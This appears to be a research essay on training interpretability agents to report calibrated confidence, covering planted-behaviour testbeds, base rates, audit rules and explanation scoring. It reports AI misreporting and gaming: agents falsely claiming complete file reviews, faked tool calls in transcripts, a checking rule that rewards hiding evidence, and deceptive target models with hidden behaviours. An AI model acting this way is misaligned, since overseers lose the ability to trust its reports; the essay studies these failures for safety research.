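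Varying the number of examples from 3 to 50 would give the same claim weak support in one episode and strong support in another. Which tool is useful also depends on the number of examples. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to a decision, improved accuracy by about ten points with three examples and about five points with ten. However, Zhong and colleagues drew the examples at random, so training on their testbed can't yet teach an agent which experiment to run next.

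Training on hidden behaviours could fail because there are too few of them. An agent that memorised the 14 behaviours and named any ten would succeed 71% of the time without investigating anything, which beats every score reported so far. Requiring a single claim with a probability would remove most of that advantage, but the agent would still be choosing from a list that no real auditor has. New circuits and decision rules are easier to make. Gupta and colleagues needed one to eight hours on a single graphics card for most of their networks, and had GPT-4 write some of the programs.

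### Base rates

Suppose an agent's patching results are four times more probable if its claim is true than if it is false. On a testbed where half of the candidate claims are true, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 4 to 1, so the agent should report 0.8. In the field, perhaps only a fifth of the claims it considers are true. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, and the same evidence gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, so the agent should report 0.5. If it still reports 0.8, as it learned to in training, half of the claims with this evidence will be false.

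The agent read its results correctly, but it also learned the testbed's base rate. A proper scoring rule doesn't discourage this, because 0.8 was correct on the testbed.

Published detection figures have the same weakness. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a test for detecting models trained on private documents against the rules. On one dataset, with 50 offending and 50 compliant models, the test flagged 67% of the offenders and 10% of the compliant models, so 87% of its flags were correct. At the same rates, only 63% of flags would be correct if one model in five were an offender, and 26% if one in twenty were.

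When both base rates are known, a user can correct the number. If $c$ is the confidence the agent learned to report, $\pi_{\text{test}}$ the share of true claims on the testbed and $\pi_{\text{field}}$ the share in the field, the corrected confidence $c'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{field}}}{1-\pi_{\text{field}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{test}}}{1-\pi_{\text{test}}}$$

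Nobody knows $\pi_{\text{field}}$ for claims about attention heads. It also depends on the agent, since a cautious agent considers claims that are more likely to be true. A trainer could instead vary the base rate between batches and state it in the instructions. The reward would then favour an agent that combines the stated rate with its evidence, and a user could supply their own estimate of the rate. The decision-rule models would suit this because the share of relevant fields is exactly one fifth for rules with two fields and two fifths for rules with four.

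The mix of training models affects what an explainer reports. When Shenoy and colleagues included a group of models with harmless planted behaviours in training, correct reports on the hidden-behaviour benchmark fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They think the add-on had learned to expect harmless behaviour. Every model in that benchmark hides something worrying, so a shift towards reporting harmless behaviour lowers the score. The same shift might be an improvement for an auditor whose models are mostly fine, but measuring that would require null cases.

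The correction also assumes that evidence is equally strong on planted and natural models. Suppose the patching result appears for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones on planted models, but for 60% and 30% on natural ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 2. If a fifth of claims are true, the right confidence after seeing the result on a natural model is 0.33, but the formula would still give 0.5.

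### How the strength of evidence varies between targets

There is good evidence that this second kind of shift happens, even from one planted model to another. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to cite fields that had nothing to do with the real rule. The table shows how often a language model with ten examples predicted new decisions correctly:

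| The target model's explanations | Examples only | Examples and the explanation | Examples and relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

When the target's explanation was true, reading it worked at least as well as examining the target's internals. When the explanation was missing or false, the only internal tools that helped reliably were gradient-based methods such as relevance patching, not the logit lens, sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing.

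An agent trained only on truthful targets would learn to trust whatever a target says about itself, which would be justified during training. It would then also trust deceptive targets, which worry auditors most. Training on all three kinds of target would at least give the agent an incentive to check explanations against behaviour before relying on them.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that results also depend on how they planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations showing it, and used weaker or stronger training to stop the models confessing. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read or alter the target's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest combination, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger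 training against confessing.

Agents often fail to use even the tools that provide a real signal. In two thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, the agent never called it. In other runs, a tool showed features related to competitive programming for a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A tool meant to make targets more honest made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the success rate with it fell to 22.3%. An agent that ignored its best tool should report that it has little evidence. An agent that received a confession should know how often innocent models confess, which it can learn only from null cases.

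The one direct comparison between planted and natural circuits is small. Khan and colleagues ran their agent on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model. They determined the components' reference roles themselves through targeted experiments, and people graded the agent's answers.

| Underlying model | Description quality on planted circuits | Natural circuit: correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
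|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini went from joint best on the planted circuits to far worst on the natural one. It often treated a component as a cause because the right answer was visible in the component's output, even though changing the component had little effect. The natural circuit included such misleading components, whereas every component the agent had to explain in the benchmark had a real role. If Gemini had learned its confidence from the planted circuits, it would have been badly overconfident on the natural one. Ten components are too few to show how common such reversals are, but it looks as though null cases could fix the cause.

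### Blind spots

Training on planted models can also make the explainer worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made secret-word models from Qwen3-8B using five words, including "leaf" and "moon". They trained a separate oracle on each model's activations, expecting it might become a specialist at reading that model. On models trained purely to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret.

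A simple classifier could still recover the word from the oracle's internal state, and undoing the training changes in the oracle's middle layers partly restored the right answer. When Bersia and Gaintseva hid both "leaf" and "moon" in one model, the oracle trained on "leaf" could read "moon" but had trouble reading "leaf", and the reverse was true of the other oracle. The effect was much smaller on models trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

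The oracles probably learned to treat the secret word as background. They all trained on the standard questions that Karvonen and colleagues used, so the word was constantly present in the activations but hardly ever relevant to the answer, and ignoring it would not have made their answers worse. If that is the cause, rewarding the oracle for naming the word might prevent the blind spot, as might training one oracle on many models with different secrets. Neither is certain to work, and the experiment covers only five words and one base model. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the issue by training only on activations from the original model.

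The affected oracles often stayed confident while giving the wrong word, which could miscalibrate an agent that used one as a tool. The usual precaution of testing on new concepts would miss this fault because the oracles fail on the concepts they were trained on, so a trainer should test on both.

### Too clean to teach calibration?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against planted testbeds. Across 33 fine-tuned models, comparing activations before and after fine-tuning revealed what the models had been taught, even when the input text was unrelated to it. The planted signal overpowered the traces of ordinary chat training. An agent trained on such models would learn that a single comparison is usually conclusive, and would be too quick to report 0.95 confidence on a natural model where the same comparison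 is inconclusive.

Planted circuits are also unrealistically tidy. Each network that Gupta and colleagues trained performs one task, so an agent trained on such networks would have little chance to learn to report that a head has several unrelated roles and no simple description. That may often be the right report for a head in a naturally trained network.

Planted testbeds are useful mostly because the alternatives are worse. Published circuits are few, some have doubtful labels, and agents may remember them. The 720 decision-rule models yield 7,200 claims of the form "the decision depends on this field", each with an exact answer. A trainer can also make planted models less clean by mixing in other training data. For this reason, ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues used. A smaller share may make little difference, however.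 Zhong and colleagues made a fifth of the training data unrelated text in one version and unrelated instructions in another. In the instruction version, accuracy with relevance patching fell only from 87.6% to 86.3%.

Imperfect transfer can still be useful. Models trained with RLCR kept some of their ability to rank answers on new question sets, even where their confidence numbers were far off, and interpretability agents trained on planted testbeds might do the same. But greater variety within a testbed may not improve transfer beyond it much. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour categories used to train Qwen3-14B from one to seven, the share of correct reports on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On the hidden-behaviour benchmark, it rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

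A trainer could get a first answer by planting the same mechanisms at several strengths, with unrelated data making up none, half, or nine tenths of the data used to plant them. The trainer would train an agent only on the models planted without unrelated data, then test it on the others. If the agent's confidence falls along with its accuracy as the signal gets weaker, it has learned to judge evidence. If it keeps reporting 0.9 confidence while its accuracy drops, it has learned what planted models look like, and there is little reason to expect its confidence to be more reliable on natural models.

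The deciding test would compare three agents on natural models, using claims that researchers can check with fresh experiments. One agent would have no calibration training, one would be trained on clean testbeds, and one would be trained on diluted testbeds with null cases and varied base rates. Researchers would rescale all three agents' confidence in the same way, using a few labelled natural claims, so that a wrong base rate doesn't decide the result. They would then measure how well each agent's confidence separates true claims from false ones. With 100 of each, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.04, so the test could detect an improvement of 0.1 but not one of 0.03. If neither trained agent beats the untrained one by 0.1, planted labels probably don't justify the reinforcement learning. If only the agent trained on diluted testbeds does, today's testbeds are too clean,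 which their builders can fix.

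## Training signals where the true mechanism is unknown

Testbeds with planted mechanisms give a trainer exact labels, but only for those mechanisms. To train an agent on head 2.6 itself, or on a model nobody has studied, the trainer has to score something that can be measured without knowing the mechanism. The agent then becomes calibrated about that measurement, which may not be what a reader wants to know.

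### Predicting what an edit will do

A correct explanation should help someone predict how the target model will behave when its input changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to create labels with CHIVE, a pipeline from Anthropic and its Fellows Program. CHIVE samples 30 responses from a target model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model flags unexpected behaviour in the responses. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

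In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

For each edit, the claim is that it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between 15 and 50 makes it less likely that a label is wrong by chance, since the standard error of a change measured on 30 responses per version is at most 13 points. For training data, Karvonen and colleagues sampled only 10 responses per version, so the standard error can be as high as 22 points and more of those labels are probably wrong. The false claims are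 plausible because each was a hypothesis the agent chose to test.

The agent also writes an explanation of each behaviour, for example that Gemma relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues don't use these explanations as an answer key. A language model wrote them, and many are probably partly wrong or incomplete, even when they sound convincing. The measured effect of an edit doesn't depend on how well the agent reasoned.

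These labels suit a Brier score. An interpretability agent would give each claim a probability, and the trainer would run the edit and score the probability against the result. For head 2.6, the trainer could withhold a patching experiment from the agent and ask for the probability that replacing the head's output on 50 new prompts lowers the probability of the correct name by at least 0.1.

An agent can predict the result of a held-back experiment without knowing the mechanism. If "copies the previous token" and "copies any recent name" imply the same drop on the gift prompts, an agent with the wrong explanation still earns full reward. The trainer needs experiments for which rival explanations imply different results, and finding those is much of the work of interpretability research. The trainer must also prevent the agent from running the held-back experiment itself.

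### Whether interpretability tools improve the predictions

Karvonen and colleagues also used their claims to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder (which splits an activation into many features, few of them active at once). None of the tools improved its predictions on either of two target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 tuned the prompts and settings overnight.

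The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly described the part of the prompt as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Its output helped with the random-number mistake, but cases where a tool missed the cause or misled the predictor offset such gains.

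An agent trained on these claims might learn to ignore its activation-reading tools, because reading the conversation works just as well. Its confidence could then be well calibrated without being based on the target's internals. The test excluded patching because it is too similar to running the edit, so the test doesn't show whether patching would help.

The researchers accept that predicting the results of these edits is useless in itself, since anyone who can sample from the model can run them. They defend the test as a proxy for questions that no other method can check, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, because interpretability tools matter most there. Questions of the same form with known answers are the closest substitute, and a tool that fails on them gives little reason to trust it on harder ones.

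The main argument against the proxy is that it covers only causes that a prompt edit can isolate. In a blog post on the same work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of their behaviours are fairly simple, while audits of new models examine behaviours such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. Auditors also often ask what a model believed, not what would have changed its behaviour. But "the model thought bypassing its permissions was legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought otherwise, which is a claim about how an edit would change its behaviour.

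The proxy argument seems better at ruling tools out than at approving them. The same is true for confidence. An agent that is badly calibrated about simple edits shouldn't be trusted on hidden motives, but good calibration on the edits wouldn't be enough to justify that trust.

### Training models to explain themselves

The same labels can train a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to say whether an edit would change what they had done. Both improved on new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. Training on the written explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak models predict the target's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often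 wrong.

Those models learned from fixed answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) make the most direct use of reinforcement learning for this purpose in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, they change "Jordan stayed late at the office" to "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and $M$ be 1 if the model's explanation mentions it. The reward is 1 when $M = I$ and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them gets an average reward of only 0.5.

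Before training, the correlation between mention ($M$) and influence ($I$) was close to zero. After training with random words, it was 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. With user opinions, it was 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. If the errors were evenly split, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that mention and influence agreed about 83% of the time. The correlation reached 0.69 on question sets left out of the training data. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Llama trained on random words had a correlation of 0.18 on user opinions, and neither the reverse direction nor Qwen showed the same effect.

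These figures may not be fully reliable. The paper's pair of results for user opinions matches, to three decimals, its pair for supervised training on a different task, so one pair may be a copying error. Cheah and colleagues also computed influence only once, from the model before training. They write in one place that they tested explanations against the trained model's current decisions and in another that they used the original decisions, which are different tests if training changed the model's answers.

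Out-of-date labels may do less harm than expected. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on fixed explanations of its earlier behaviour, with a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour. The model still drifted somewhat, and where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old behaviour better. If an interpretability agent studies a separate, frozen target, the labels don't go out of date, because training the agent doesn't change the target.

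The all-or-nothing reward is the bigger limitation for calibration. If the model thinks an insertion mattered with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ for mentioning it and $1-p$ for leaving it out. It should therefore mention the insertion whenever $p$ is above 0.5, and a reader can't tell 0.55 from 0.95. Asking the model for a probability and scoring it against $I$ with a Brier score would preserve that difference. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence.

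Success with planted influences can also overstate progress. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model when its written reasoning lets a second model predict its answer to a changed question. This improved the second model's score by 35 points when the change removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points for more general changes to the question. The gains also didn't extend to hints against an answer. Having a language model rewrite the unfaithful reasoning was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

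### Checking only some of the claims

Experiments take computing time, so a trainer may be able to check only a few claims per report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that checking only the claims the agent calls most important can make a proper scoring rule reward dishonesty.

In their verification game, a model reports how much each of $m$ factors in its input influenced its answer. Let $p_j$ be the reported influence of factor $j$ and $\Delta_j$ the true chance that replacing the factor changes the answer. To check a factor, the verifier replaces it $n$ times and penalizes the squared difference between $p_j$ and the share of replacements that changed the answer. The expected penalty for a checked factor is

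$$(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The second term is noise from using only a few replacements, and even an honest report incurs it. If the chance of a check is fixed, the noise doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still best. But suppose the verifier has $k$ checks and allocates them in proportion to the reported influences. The expected reward becomes

$$U(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{k\,p_j}{\sum_l p_l}\left[(p_j-\Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right]$$

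A factor with a reported influence of zero is never checked, so it costs nothing.

An agent might report on two attention heads to a trainer who can check only one of them, using three patching runs. Patching head A always changes the target's answer, and patching head B changes it half the time. If the agent reports 1 for head A and 0.5 for head B, the trainer checks head B a third of the time, and the expected penalty is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{0.25}{3} \approx 0.028$. If it reports 1 and 0, the trainer always checks head A and the penalty is zero, so the agent does better by hiding head B's effect.

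Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the highest expected reward. It suppressed 36.9% of factors to zero. A bonus for each reported factor made the agent exaggerate instead, giving factors with no influence a score of about 0.39.

Their remedy is to reserve a fraction $\alpha$ of the checks and spread it evenly over all factors, whatever the report says. The expected number of checks on factor $j$ is then

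$$\sigma_j(p) = \alpha\frac{k}{m} + (1-\alpha)\frac{k\,p_j}{\sum_l p_l}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, about 98% of the simulated reports were truthful, and the total budget did not increase. Logarithmic and spherical scores gave the same result, so the problem comes from the checking rule, not the Brier score.

However, 10% isn't always enough. The theorem in the paper compares honesty only with reporting zero for everything, and the two-head agent suppresses just one head. Its expected penalties under a 10% floor are:

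| Patching runs per check | Honest report | Head B hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.014 |

With three runs, the floor would have to exceed about 18% before the agent earned more by reporting head B honestly than by hiding it. With ten runs, a 10% floor is enough, and the agent's best report for head B is just under 0.5. A trainer who can't add runs could choose every check at random, or divide each penalty by the probability of the check that produced it. Dividing the penalties makes the checking probabilities cancel out of the expected reward, though a rarely checked claim will occasionally bring a very large penalty.

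When the researchers showed five commercial language models the expected payoff of each report, the models almost always chose the report with the highest one. They chose it much less often when they had to work out the incentive from a description of the rule. The second result should give trainers little reassurance, because reinforcement learning favours higher-scoring reports whether or not the agent understands why they score higher.

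Even with random checks, the agent would be calibrated only about the effects of replacing one component at a time. If two heads can each do the same job, replacing either one alone may change nothing. An accurate influence score would then be zero for both, although the target needs at least one of them.

### Scores from feature activations

For features found by a sparse autoencoder, a trainer can test an explanation by writing text that fits it and seeing whether the feature responds. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use this as a training signal. Their explainer receives a feature's vector and writes several candidate explanations. Another language model writes a set of texts $T_e$ to match each explanation $e$, and the target model processes them. With $a_t$ as the feature's activation on text $t$, the score is

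$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t$$

The researchers pair the highest-scoring explanation for each feature with a plausible one that scored clearly lower. They then train the explainer on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which teaches it to prefer the higher-scoring explanation. They repeat this once with new candidate explanations from the improved explainer.

The training worked well in the paper's tests. For one layer of Gemma-2-27B, the trained explainer's explanations scored 53.6% on a measure of whether texts based on them activate the feature, compared with 44.4% for explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one feature, a text based on the older description, "coding syntax and elements related to web development", did not activate it, while the trained explainer correctly named the Dart programming language.

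The score depends only on the feature's strongest response to any one text, so an explanation that lists five possible triggers can earn full marks if one is right. The explainer described another feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text listing such titles activated it strongly. That result can't show whether film titles matter or the word alone would activate the feature.

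A trainer could ask the agent for the probability that a new text matching the description will activate the feature, and score that instead of the maximum. This would calibrate the agent only on whether matching texts activate the feature. The agent could be right that Dart code does and still miss everything else that does. The score also wouldn't cover the feature's effect on the target's output. In the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, the explanations by He and colleagues remained good at identifying which inputs activate a feature but got worse at describing its effect on the output.

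### Scoring items that give away the answer

A more common score uses existing text. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, stores tests in which a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 of these tests on 500 features of GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the passages that activated the feature, the strongest activation was exactly in the centre because the software had cropped the passage around it. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without reading the explanation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read it.

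The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. If the marks on the non-activating passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of position, scored 0.969. There is little sign that the language models used these cues. They rarely followed the centre cue on the few passages where it pointed to the wrong answer.

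An explainer can't exploit the centre cue directly, because it doesn't choose the marks. The risk is greater if the trainer also trains the scorer. When Chen trained a small scorer on the stored passages, a version that never saw the explanations reached 83% of the normal version's score. With such a scorer, good and bad explanations would earn nearly the same reward. An agent trained to predict its own score would learn to be confident in all its explanations, and it would appear well calibrated by the trainer's measure.

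Chen recommends reporting each explanation's score alongside the scores of the best rule that ignores the explanation and of an explanation shuffled from another feature. On passages cut from natural text at random positions, one commercial scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right explanation and at 0.013 when it had a shuffled one. A trainer could reward the difference between the two scores, so that an explanation gets no credit for answers the scorer would have got right without it.

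### Why good reconstructions can contain false claims

Natural language autoencoders replace the judge with a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from its description. Training did not reduce false claims, although the method's developers had expected it to because deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Lek and colleagues report that, in the four autoencoders the developers released, the source text contradicts or fails to support 76% to 93% of the claims. The descriptions are still informative, since a model that reads only the description can pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

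The reconstruction reward tolerates a false detail as long as the rest of the description helps, and it can also give a true detail no credit. Suppose all activations have length 1, and let $\mu(z)$ be the average of the activations that a description $z$ could refer to. The lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the error remains 2. Lek and colleagues designed their richer reconstruction reward partly to give credit for this kind of information.

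A reader could use confidence trained on reconstruction error to judge how closely a second model could rebuild the activation, but not to decide which sentence in the description to believe.

### Swapping heads that share a description

Other checks test whether a report fits together. If an agent says that two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the target model. Haklay and colleagues swap the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). They measure how far each swap moves the target's predictions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the original and new probabilities for the next token:

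$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

They then calculate a silhouette score for the agent's groups of heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all heads. A positive score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The last column gives the rank correlation between this score and agreement with the published groups.

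| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Gift recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The agent's groups were better than random, but usually less coherent than the published ones. The correlation disappeared on the Pythia circuit, which contains head 2.6. Either the swap test works poorly there or the published groups are a poor standard. The second explanation is plausible because of the doubts about head 2.6.

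Haklay and colleagues call the metric a proof of concept. It ignores the wording of the descriptions, so a group of interchangeable heads would score just as well if the agent falsely claimed that they all translate English into Welsh. An agent could still use the test to practise calibration, by estimating the probability that swapping two heads will change the model's predictions by less than a set amount. The trainer would need to choose the pairs, because otherwise the agent could avoid being tested by describing every head differently.

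### Comparing the report with the log

Some claims in a report are about the agent's own work, such as "I patched this head on 50 prompts", and can be checked against the trace. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often such claims are false. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as checking a code repository for security problems, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

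Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. This is how they reported those incomplete reviews:

| Report on an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the review was complete | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

The first two categories make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file.

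Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents led to more complete reviews, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce misleading claims by training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews from the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward work that only looks complete, though they didn't test this.

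These were file reviews, and nobody seems to have measured the same rates for interpretability agents. The method would be easy to apply to them, because a program can count the patching runs in a trace and compare the reported numbers with the tool output. In the printed run on head 9.9, such a program could check the reported drop in the probability of the correct name and flag the remark about evolution as unsupported, because nothing in the trace matches it.

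A trainer doesn't need a probability for these claims, since the agent can look up the answer. A penalty for any mismatch with the log would be enough, applied before the confidence reward so that good predictions can't make up for invented experiments. But an accurate account of a badly designed experiment would still pass. The agent also must not be able to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR that found faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts. The agents had expected a scorer to read the transcripts.
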